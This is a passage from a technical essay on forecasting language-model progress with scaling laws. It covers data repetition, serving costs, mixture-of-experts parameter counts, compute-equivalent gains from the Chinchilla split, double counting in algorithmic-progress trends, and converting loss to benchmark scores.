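In these experiments, a token's second appearance was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh token. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. That is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300.

Chai and Xiong also found a limit on useful compute. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, using more compute makes the model worse, however the developer splits it between parameters and epochs. Under the 2023 law, extra compute eventually stops helping but never hurts.

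It seems reasonable for a projection to assume that developers can train on the same text about four times before repetition makes it much less useful. But the 300-trillion-token estimate already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by four would count the same gain twice.

There is also some reason to doubt that the penalty for training for four epochs will stay small relative to the reducible loss. The simple penalty depends on the ratio N/U, so it doesn't shrink as models and datasets grow together, while the reducible loss does. Under the refit, the best run of mid-2028 has 28 trillion parameters and 380 trillion tokens. If only 95 trillion of those tokens were unique, the penalty would be 0.020 nats, as large as the reducible loss at that scale. This estimate applies a law fitted to small models to one about 28,000 times larger than the largest of them, so it could easily be wrong.

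The penalty for repeating data also depends on the training method. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, raising weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero) to ten times its usual value cut P by about 70%, though it made single-epoch training slightly worse. That would lower the penalty in this example to 0.006 nats. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applied the 2023 law to diffusion language models and concluded that they do better than ordinary ones when data is scarce. A law for repeated data is therefore specific to a training recipe, and developers will change the recipe if text becomes the bottleneck.

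### Models that serve many users

The Chinchilla law gives the model size and amount of training data that minimise loss for a given training budget. A developer with many users also pays to run the model, and the cost per token is proportional to model size. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added this cost to the calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla law implies.

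Serving takes about 2N operations per token, a third as many as training. If the model processes Q tokens over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NQ

The developer wants the lowest total for a given loss. Raising N by 1% raises both terms by 1%, while raising D by 1% raises only the first. At the optimum, the gains in loss have to be in the same proportion as these costs:

αA/N^α = r · βB/D^β, with r = 1 + Q/(3D)

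This is the same condition as for the cost of data, except that r is now greater than 1. The developer stops adding parameters earlier because each one adds a serving cost as well as a training cost.

The table below applies this to the refit. Every model in it reaches the same loss as the best model for 10^26 FLOP, about 1.880 nats. The last column compares each model's total for training and serving with the total for the model in the first row.

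| Tokens served | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Total compute (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | – |
| 10 trillion | 830 billion | 20 trillion | 25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2% |
| 100 trillion | 504 billion | 42 trillion | 83 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 25% |
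| 1,000 trillion | 305 billion | 142 trillion | 465 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 8.7 × 10^26 | 59% |

At 100 trillion served tokens, the best model is half the size and trains on two and a half times as much text. It costs 27% more to train and half as much to run.

Zhao and Ren give a formula for the number of tokens a smaller model must serve before its total compute, including training, matches that of a larger model of equal quality. This break-even point is the extra compute needed to train the smaller model divided by the compute it saves on each served token. For a model exactly half the size of the one in the first row, it is about 26 trillion tokens.

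The last row is probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some with as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality kept improving up to that ratio. But they found that scaling laws fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimate how much additional tokens help at extreme ratios. A developer would need more text than the table shows, or would settle for a larger model.

For a projection, it is often easier to forecast the ratio of serving compute to training compute than to forecast Q. If that ratio is x, then r = 1 + x, and for a given training budget the best number of tokens per parameter rises by a factor of

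r^(2/(α+β))

Under the refit, the exponent is 2.8. If serving a model takes as much compute as training it, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is therefore about seven times the training-only optimum, or around 110 tokens per parameter. A ratio 20 times the training-only optimum would make sense if serving took about twice as much compute as training.

The cost of data fits into the same formula:

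r = (6ND + 2NQ) / (6ND + D·K′(D))

Serving costs raise r, while expensive text lowers it. The two also interact, because serving favors smaller models trained for longer, which use up text faster. If serving takes as much compute as training, the optimal dataset is 2.6 times larger and reaches the size of the stock of public text in spring 2027 instead of mid-2028.

### Repeated sampling

A developer can also use extra compute at inference to draw several answers to each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds a term for k, the number of answers, to the Chinchilla formula:

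L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The loss here measures the chance that at least one of the k answers is correct. With a fixed amount of inference compute per token, C_inf, the model can draw k = C_inf/(2N) answers, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. The condition for the best size becomes

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The last term is always positive, so it pushes towards a smaller model. Unlike with serving volume, the smaller model here gives better results as well as costing less.

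The researchers fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They then compared small models trained for much longer than usual with ordinary Chinchilla-style ones, giving both the same training compute and the same inference compute. The small models scored higher on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter scored 49.9% with about 27 attempts per question. The best Chinchilla-style model, which had 455 million parameters, scored 27.3% with two attempts.

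On other tasks both scores were close to zero (0.14% against 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions), which makes those wins less informative. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the best ratio fell somewhat. None of the models had more than a billion parameters, and the scoring assumes that something can pick out the correct answer. A forecaster could use this result to raise the expected ratio for models that solve checkable problems, such as coding or mathematics, but the result is weak evidence about how far to raise it.

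### Total and active parameters

For the mixture-of-experts models mentioned in section 4, the ratio of training tokens to parameters can vary widely depending on whether one counts total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio of about 20, or 400 per active parameter, which is about 20 times that ratio.

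Which number to use depends on the quantity being forecast:

- **Training compute and serving compute** depend on active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, 6 × N × D gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10^24. With total parameters it would give 6 × 10^25.
- **Memory** depends on total parameters, since the hardware has to hold all of them.
- **Loss** depends on both. A law for dense models gives a rough range if the forecaster puts in the active count for the pessimistic end and the total count for the optimistic end.

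For DeepSeek-V3, the refit predicts a loss of 1.95 nats using the active parameter count and 1.89 using the total count. This gap is large compared with the differences between scaling laws, so forecasting a sparse model's loss requires a law fitted to sparse models.

Published laws and databases differ in whether they count active or total parameters. Zhao and Ren define N as the number of active parameters, and Epoch AI lists training tokens per parameter both ways. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* divides tokens by total parameters, which makes sparse models look much closer to the Chinchilla ratio than they do in Epoch AI's trend.

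### The ratios developers choose

The table below combines figures from *Synthetic pretraining tracker* and Epoch AI, with both ratios calculated from the rounded sizes.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
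| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 55 | 1,290 |
| Qwen3-235B | May 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,640 |
| Qwen3-32B | May 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 188 | 188 |
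| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 31 | 950 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |

Every model in the table was trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter, and smaller models have even higher ratios. Alibaba trained the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens as the largest. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, six times the highest ratio that Sardana and colleagues tested.

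Part of the spread also comes from developers training every model in a family on the same dataset. The ratio then depends at least as much on the amount of text the developer had as on any calculation of the best split.

Epoch AI's trend of 3.1-fold annual growth in training tokens per active parameter may have slowed. The two models from 2026 have lower ratios than either Llama 4 Maverick or Qwen3-235B, although eight models are too few to be sure. Extending the trend from 400 in mid-2025 would give a ratio of almost 12,000 by mid-2028, far more than the serving calculation could easily justify. It is safer to let the ratio level off, or to derive it from a forecast of serving compute.

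Running the serving calculation backwards shows how much demand would justify a developer's choice of model size and training data. Under the refit, the split between the two for Llama 3-70B is optimal if the model processes about 65 trillion tokens in its lifetime. The same calculation gives 16 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, but it should give a figure near zero, because Meta chose that model's size using a law that ignores serving. So part of the apparent demand comes from using the wrong law for Meta's data.

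These figures also cover only models whose developers disclose them. For the leading closed models, *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives rough figures of 5 trillion parameters and tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to well over 100 tokens per total parameter.

### How quickly developers adopt a new law

The large open models of mid-2022 still had the old ratios of training tokens to parameters (section 4). LLaMA-65B, which was close to the new ratio, came out 11 months after the Chinchilla paper. For models released over the next seven months, Epoch AI lists 25 tokens per parameter for Falcon-40B, 29 for Llama 2-70B and 19 for Falcon-180B.

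Developers soon began training on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla optimum. Llama 2-7B had 286 tokens per parameter, and Yi-34B, released in November 2023, had 91. Only the very largest dense models stayed fairly close to the optimum, such as Nemotron-4 340B, with 26 in June 2024. The optimum was therefore an accurate guide to what developers would build for only about a year, and after that it was accurate for a shrinking group of models.

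Ratios near 20 tokens per parameter aren't always evidence that developers adopted the Chinchilla scaling law, either. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 50 tokens per parameter, came out six weeks after the Chinchilla paper. Its developers can hardly have planned and completed the run in that time, so they must have had other reasons for using so much text.

The lag can also be negative, as when DeepMind used its law to train Chinchilla before publishing it. Other developers lacked this advantage, apparently even Google Brain, which had the same parent company. In a comment on the 2022 forecast, Nardo says that Google Brain wasted about $9 million training PaLM because DeepMind had not shared its results. Nardo gives no source, but the claim fits PaLM's low ratio of training tokens to parameters and its release within days of the Chinchilla paper.

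A forecaster could therefore use different adoption dates for different groups of developers. The laboratory that publishes a law might have adopted it some months before publication, and its latest models may already include the gain. Adding the gain to a trend fitted to those models would count it twice. For other developers, a lag of six to twelve months after publication fits the Chinchilla case, unless they had already found something similar in private. The forecaster should assume they move towards a tokens-per-parameter ratio adjusted for serving and data costs, since almost none of them stayed at the training-only optimum for long.

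## How much compute the new law saves

Once developers adopt a better split between model size and data, they reach a lower loss with the same training compute. Forecasters can more safely express this improvement as the factor by which a developer using the old split would have to increase compute to reach the same loss. Subtracting the loss that one law predicts from the loss that the other predicts gives a meaningless result.

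### Why predicted losses can't be compared across laws

Nardo plotted the percentage difference between the losses that the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws predict for a wide range of model and dataset sizes. The Chinchilla law predicts the higher loss over most of the range, including for very large models, whether they grow along the Kaplan path, the Chinchilla path or the historical trend. One exception is a 10-billion-parameter model with unlimited data, for which the Kaplan formula gives 1.95 nats and the Chinchilla formula 1.85. Taken at face value, the comparison implies slower AI progress, even though the Chinchilla law came with a better way to train models.

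For PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, Kaplan's formula predicts a loss of 1.52 nats and the published Chinchilla formula predicts 1.92. These losses aren't directly comparable, because the formulas predict loss on different text, split into different tokens.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) surveys fitted irreducible losses, which range from 1.68 to 2.01 nats, depending mostly on the dataset. That spread is about eight times the 0.042 nats that PaLM lost, according to the published Chinchilla coefficients, by splitting its compute poorly between parameters and data.

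The tokenizer matters even more. Loss is an average per token, so longer tokens raise it even if the model predicts the text equally well. Meta's move from 3.17 to 3.94 characters per token would raise a loss of 1.90 nats per token to 2.36. Dividing the loss by the average number of characters per token removes this effect, if the paper reports that number. The amount of preceding text a model can use also affects its loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that, each year, longer contexts may have lowered losses by 10% to 60% as much as better algorithms did.

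The Kaplan formula also has no floor on loss, so Nardo doesn't take the comparison at face value and leaves a more careful one to later work.

Subtracting one formula's predicted loss from the other's makes sense when both formulas describe the same text and tokenizer. The published Chinchilla coefficients predict a loss of 1.924 nats for PaLM and the 2024 refit predicts 1.950, so a forecaster who switches to the refit should raise the predicted loss by 0.026 nats. This corrects the prediction for one model but doesn't measure how much compute a better split between parameters and data would save.

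### Converting a better split into compute

To compare two splits, a forecaster can evaluate both under the same law:

1. Take the N and D that a developer would choose for budget C under the old law.
2. Put them into the new law and read off the loss.
3. Find the smaller budget C′ at which the new law's best split reaches the same loss.
4. Divide C by C′.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain. The reducible loss along the optimum falls as C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β), so steps 3 and 4 reduce to one formula:

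gain = (R_old / R_best)^(1/γ)

R_old is the sum of the size and data penalties under the old split, and R_best is their sum under the best split of the same budget. The irreducible loss E cancels out.

If the old model is k times the best size for its budget, the gain depends only on k and the two exponents:

gain = [(β·k^(−α) + α·k^β) / (α+β)]^(1/γ)

For small errors, this is close to exp[½(α+β)(ln k)²].

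The term comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which compares ways of improving models after training, including techniques as different as web browsing and better prompts. For each technique, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much training compute a model without it would need to perform as well as a model with it, then divided that by the compute used to train the model with it. This scales the old method up to match the new one, whereas the steps above scale the new method down to match the old. The two calculations agree if the gain is the same at every scale, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

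The estimated saving also depends on which law is used to compare the splits, because each law's recommended split is optimal under that law. The 2024 refit puts the best split for PaLM's budget at 154 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens. Under the Kaplan formula, that model would have a loss of 1.59 nats, worse than PaLM's 1.52. DeepMind's head-to-head training runs settled the choice between Kaplan and Chinchilla. For a newer law that nobody has tested this way, a forecaster could calculate the gain under both the old and new laws and take a weighted average of the logarithms, with the weights from section 3.

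### How much compute PaLM could have saved

PaLM's compute budget, calculated as C = 6ND, was 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the calculation under the two sets of Chinchilla coefficients, the second from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| | Published coefficients | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM's size penalty | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| PaLM's data penalty | 0.192 | 0.093 |
| PaLM's reducible loss (R_old) | 0.234 | 0.133 |
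| Reducible loss with the best split (R_best) | 0.192 | 0.121 |
| R_old / R_best | 1.219 | 1.102 |
| 1/γ | 6.51 | 5.61 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Cheapest model that matches PaLM | 35 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 116 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens |
| Compute for that model | 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

Under the published coefficients, Google could have reached PaLM's loss with 3.6 times less compute. Under the refit, the saving is only 1.7-fold.

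The saving shrinks because the refit puts the best model size much closer to PaLM's. The published coefficients give 63 billion parameters for PaLM's budget, which makes PaLM 8.6 times too large, compared with 3.5 times under the refit. The refit's exponents increase the saving for a model that is too large by a given factor. If PaLM had been 8.6 times too large under those exponents, the saving would have been 4.6-fold. Rounding explains about a third of the gap between the two savings on a log scale, since DeepMind's unrounded coefficients give a best size of 79 billion parameters and a 2.9-fold saving.

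The refit's figure is uncertain. Moving its best model size up or down by a factor of 1.6, the standard error that section 3 used at 10^26 FLOP, gives gains from 1.2-fold to 2.7-fold. That range is probably too wide for PaLM, because its compute budget is closer to those of the runs in the fit.

This calculation may also explain Nardo's claim that $9 million of PaLM's $12 million training cost was wasted. A 3.6-fold saving means 72% of the compute, worth about $8.7 million, was unnecessary. Under the refit, the waste is 42%, or about $5 million. Neither figure includes the cost of serving the model, and the 116-billion-parameter model would also save more than three quarters of PaLM's compute per token served.

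Other large models of the time would have gained by different amounts:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Gain, published coefficients | Gain, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

The potential saving was largest for Megatron-Turing NLG, although its developers used only a third of PaLM's compute. Among these models, the saving depended more on how unbalanced the split between model size and training data was than on how much compute was used.

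*Algorithmic progress in language models* reports a gain of 1.75-fold at GPT-2's scale and fourfold at PaLM's. According to the paper, the researchers took the lowest loss possible under the Kaplan law and calculated how much compute would be needed to match it under the Chinchilla law. The method as described can't work at PaLM's scale, because the lowest Kaplan loss is below 1.52 nats and the Chinchilla law has a floor of 1.69. The researchers presumably used the Chinchilla law to evaluate each law's split of compute between parameters and data. Their fourfold gain is close to the 3.6-fold figure for PaLM's actual split under the published coefficients.

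### Why the gain grows with compute

If the old and new laws differ only in the ratio of tokens to parameters, a model sized by the old law is too large by the same factor k at every budget, and the gain is constant. If the laws have different exponents, k changes with compute. Model size grows as C^0.73 under the Kaplan law and as C^0.51 under the refit, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies k by 1.65.

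Gundlach and colleagues worked out the gain from Kaplan to Chinchilla as a function of compute. They treated the published Chinchilla formula as true and assumed that developers had followed the Kaplan law exactly, with 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 parameters. The result is

gain(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The terms in brackets are the size and data penalties under the Kaplan split. The table gives values from this formula and from the same calculation for the refit.

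| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain, published coefficients | Gain, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 7.7 |
| 10^26 | 130 | 39 |

At about 10^19 FLOP, the published coefficients give a gain of only 1%, because the two laws recommend nearly the same model at that budget. Kaplan's team had tested a range that included budgets of this size. An improvement that grows with scale is therefore easy to miss in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale.

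For very large budgets, the data penalty dominates and the gain approaches a power law. Its exponent is 1 − b_old/b_new, where b_old and b_new are the data exponents under the old and new laws. With 0.27 for Kaplan and 0.548 for the published Chinchilla coefficients, this is 0.508, which matches Gundlach and colleagues' approximation. They suggest using the approximation from roughly 10^23 FLOP, but that threshold seems too low. The size penalty still matters at 10^23 FLOP, so the full formula gives a 7.3-fold gain while the approximation gives 3.0-fold.

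No developer made the larger savings in the table. With PaLM's compute budget, the Kaplan formula would have given a model with 2.3 trillion parameters trained on only 180 billion tokens, and switching to the new split would have brought a 26-fold gain. Google chose a much smaller model, so its potential gain was 3.6-fold under the same coefficients. A forecaster should therefore compare the new split with the one developers would otherwise have used.

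The saving also depends on the direction of the comparison. PaLM's loss could have been reached with 3.6 times less compute. Scaling up PaLM to match the lowest loss achievable with its original compute budget, however, would have taken 6.9 times as much compute with the Kaplan exponents, or 3.9 times as much at PaLM's ratio of 1.4 tokens per parameter, under the published coefficients. Because the gain varies this much, it is hard to use unless the budget and the method of scaling are also given.

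### Kaplan to Chinchilla as a share of past progress

Gundlach and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much of the progress in training efficiency came from the move to Chinchilla. They trained modern transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and similarly sized LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before the transformer. They then fitted a curve to each architecture's results and extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, a modern transformer needs 3,360 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. Because efficiency gains multiply, the shares below are shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

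| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with the Kaplan split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total, and their gains grow with scale. The last row covers better activation functions, normalisation and similar changes, as well as mixtures of experts. Its gain is about the same at every scale in these estimates.

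Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla share and ran no experiment to check it. The calculation uses the published coefficients. With the refitted ones, the gain at that scale falls from 3.7-fold to 2.3-fold, and the share falls to about 11%. The team warns that they don't know which split many developers used, so the figure isn't causal evidence about what happened.

The total is even less certain. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% moves it from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the length of the extrapolation, since the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. It also argues that much of the measured progress may have come from better data, which the experiments left out.

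The result also depends on the choice of scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises the first version of the study, extrapolates to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and attributes 91% of the gains to the two large changes. At that budget, the formula gives a 9.4-fold gain from Kaplan to Chinchilla instead of 3.7-fold.

### Measuring a gain that depends on scale

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains how to separate a gain in efficiency from the growth in compute that makes it larger. Davidson asks whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve very quickly without more hardware. Past progress would be a misleading guide to that if much of it depended on growing compute.

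Davidson uses invented numbers to compare two ways of measuring the gain from better algorithms. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. For the second measurement, the company keeps compute at the 2025 level of 10^25 FLOP and trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms. Matching that model with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain is 2.5-fold. The first measurement gives a larger gain because the 2026 model was trained with more compute.

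Davidson guesses that companies usually make the first measurement, but over only a few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the bias should be small, though it can be large over longer periods. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the first version of the Gundlach study implies that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did historically, and about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

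The gain from a new scaling law depends on the size of the training run. Under the refit, the gain over the Kaplan split rises from 7.7-fold at 10^24 FLOP to 39-fold at 10^26 FLOP. A forecaster studying a world in which governments cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP should use the 7.7-fold figure, because the 39-fold figure would overstate the gain by a factor of about five.

As compute grows, a new method's gain over an obsolete one can rise even if current methods aren't improving. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against dense transformers. Likewise, once developers have adopted the Chinchilla split, its growing advantage over the Kaplan split adds nothing to a forecast that starts from their latest models.

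### Counting the same discovery twice

Many forecasts already include a trend of algorithmic progress. They use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. That trend is made up of gains from discoveries like the Chinchilla law. A forecaster who keeps the whole trend and also multiplies by the gain from a new law counts part of that gain twice.

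The web summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models* equates the Chinchilla law with 8 to 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, which corresponds to a twofold to fourfold gain. The refit's 1.7-fold gain for PaLM corresponds to only about 6 months. On this view, the law was a large part of a normal year's progress, so a forecaster who expected a normal year had already allowed for much of it.

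Only the surprise should move the forecast:

adjustment = actual gain / gain that the trend already included

Assume, for example, a trend of threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar estimates: a halving every 8 months, threefold a year, and a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Assume also that a law worth 1.7-fold is discovered in one year out of three, on average. The trend then includes an expected gain of 1.7^(1/3), or 1.19-fold a year, from such laws, and the remaining 2.5-fold comes from everything else.

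| Case | Algorithmic gain for the year |
|---|---|
| Before any news | 3.0 |
| Law published, full gain added to the trend | 5.1 |
| Law published, only the surprise added | 4.3 |
| No law published | 2.5 |

When the law appears, the forecast should rise by a factor of 1.7/1.19 = 1.43. When a year passes without a new law, the forecast should fall by a factor of 1.19. If the trend is right, these adjustments cancel out over time. If a forecaster raises the forecast after every discovery but never lowers it after a year without one, the forecast will drift upwards even if progress stays on trend.

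The adjustment is smaller if the forecaster already expected the law. If they gave publication an 80% chance instead of one in three, the expected gain is 1.53-fold and the adjustment is only 1.11-fold. If the trend comes from models that already use the new split, no adjustment is needed.

The example also assumes that the new law doesn't affect the other 2.5-fold, which is probably too generous. Improvements often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the separate gains from all the changes between an LSTM and a modern transformer multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Researchers who work on scaling laws also have less time for other improvements. If such effects kept total progress at exactly threefold a year, a law worth 1.7-fold wouldn't change the forecast at all. The right adjustment is therefore between 1 and 1.43, and probably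 closer to 1.43 if the law took little research time to discover and doesn't overlap with other work.

A forecast can also double count gains that grow with scale. Part of the historical trend came from old discoveries becoming more valuable as compute grew, so if a new law's gain also grows with compute, the trend may already include some of that growth. A simple solution is to add the surprise once, at the compute level of the year in which developers adopt the law, and rely on the trend for any later growth.

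It is less clear whether a new law should also change the trend's growth rate. In a comment on Nardo's post, Matt Goldenberg points out that such a discovery is evidence that large improvements exist, but also leaves one fewer to find. Without a reason to think one effect outweighs the other, it seems reasonable to leave the rate unchanged.

The trend is much more uncertain than the adjustment. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 5 to 14 months (95% interval), which is a gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A correction of 1.43-fold in one year is small compared with these ranges, so a forecaster may gain more from checking the assumed trend than from refining the estimate for one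 law.

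## From predicted loss to capabilities

A new scaling law gives a forecaster a predicted loss, or a factor by which compute has become more effective, but most forecasts are about capabilities, such as how many software bugs a model will be able to fix. A forecaster can convert the predicted loss into a benchmark score, or fit the score directly to compute. Both methods can work well for small extrapolations, but neither accounts for what developers now do after pretraining. Some newer laws therefore predict scores from other inputs, such as the amount of reinforcement learning or the time an agent spends on a task.

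### From loss to score

The route through loss needs a second curve, which links the loss to the score on a particular benchmark. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form:

score = b + a·exp(c·L)

L is the loss, and researchers fit a, b and c to models they have already tested. Others use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, because scores can't exceed 100%. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), Meta predicted the log-probability of the correct answers from training compute for Llama 3, then used a sigmoid to convert the log-probability into accuracy.

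A forecaster can keep the same link between loss and capabilities under a new scaling law only if models with equal loss still have equal capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that this holds when the pretraining data stay the same, even if the models differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. A law that changes only the split between model size and amount of data meets this condition, but a law for a new mix of data may not. If it doesn't, the forecaster would have to refit the link.

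The link and the law also have to match. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law raises PaLM's predicted loss by 0.026 nats. Putting this new loss into a link fitted to losses predicted with the old coefficients would lower PaLM's predicted score, even though the model hasn't changed. Refitting the link together with the law avoids this.

### From compute to score

Krajewski's team at Apple fits accuracy directly to training compute:

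−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, and A and α differ for each benchmark. Guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test, so the team first rescales the scores to make chance zero and a perfect score one. If chance is 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute, and the curve is steepest at an accuracy of 1/e, or about 37%.

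This version assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so it can't show the effect of a new split. Krajewski and colleagues have another version for that:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula without the irreducible loss, on the assumption that a model with unlimited resources would answer everything correctly. The derivation in section 2 applies unchanged, but the coefficients now come from a benchmark, so the best split for, say, a mathematics test may differ from the best split for loss.

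### How an efficiency gain shifts the curve

If a new law makes compute m times as effective (the compute-equivalent gain from section 6), the forecaster replaces C with mC, which moves the curve of score against log compute left by log m. In the Apple formula, −log Q shrinks by a factor of m^α.

The table shows the effect of the two gains that section 6 calculated for PaLM. The value of α, 0.2, is invented.

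| Accuracy before | After a 1.7-fold gain | After a 3.6-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 92.2% |

The same law makes a visible difference on a half-solved benchmark and very little on one that models have nearly solved.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe a more general version of this shift. In their model, a few underlying abilities determine all of a model's benchmark scores, and within a family of models each ability grows in a straight line with log compute:

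ability = θ·log C + ν

Families differ only in θ and ν, which describe how efficiently they turn compute into ability. A new law with a constant gain of m raises ν by θ·log m. If the gain grows with compute as C^δ, the slope also rises, from θ to θ(1 + δ). The gain from moving from Kaplan to Chinchilla grew with compute in this way, at least for a developer who had followed Kaplan exactly.

A new law can also change the data behind an existing forecast. Many models are smaller than the training-only optimum, so their raw compute overstates how good they should be. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) correct for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. Llama 3-70B used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which they would correct to 6.1 × 10^24 under the published coefficients but 3.7 × 10^24 under the refit. Anyone who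 changes the law therefore has to recalculate the corrected compute of the old models and fit the curve again before extrapolating it.

### How well these predictions work

Krajewski's team tested the direct route on 130 training runs, using models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted each benchmark's curve to runs of at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points and the largest was 5.6, on a set of school mathematics problems. The version with separate terms for model size and data had an average error of 1.8 points on its own held-out runs, some of which used 160 tokens per parameter.

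These are good results, but frontier compute grows 6.7-fold in only about 14 months. The fit also excludes any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. The method therefore has no data to fit for tasks that current models can hardly do at all, which are often the tasks a forecaster cares about most.

The team argues that predicting capabilities directly is also more accurate than predicting them from loss, because a two-stage forecast has error from both the scaling law and the link between loss and capabilities. That may be true for predicting a score, but a forecast based on loss is easier to update for a new law, since most new laws predict loss.

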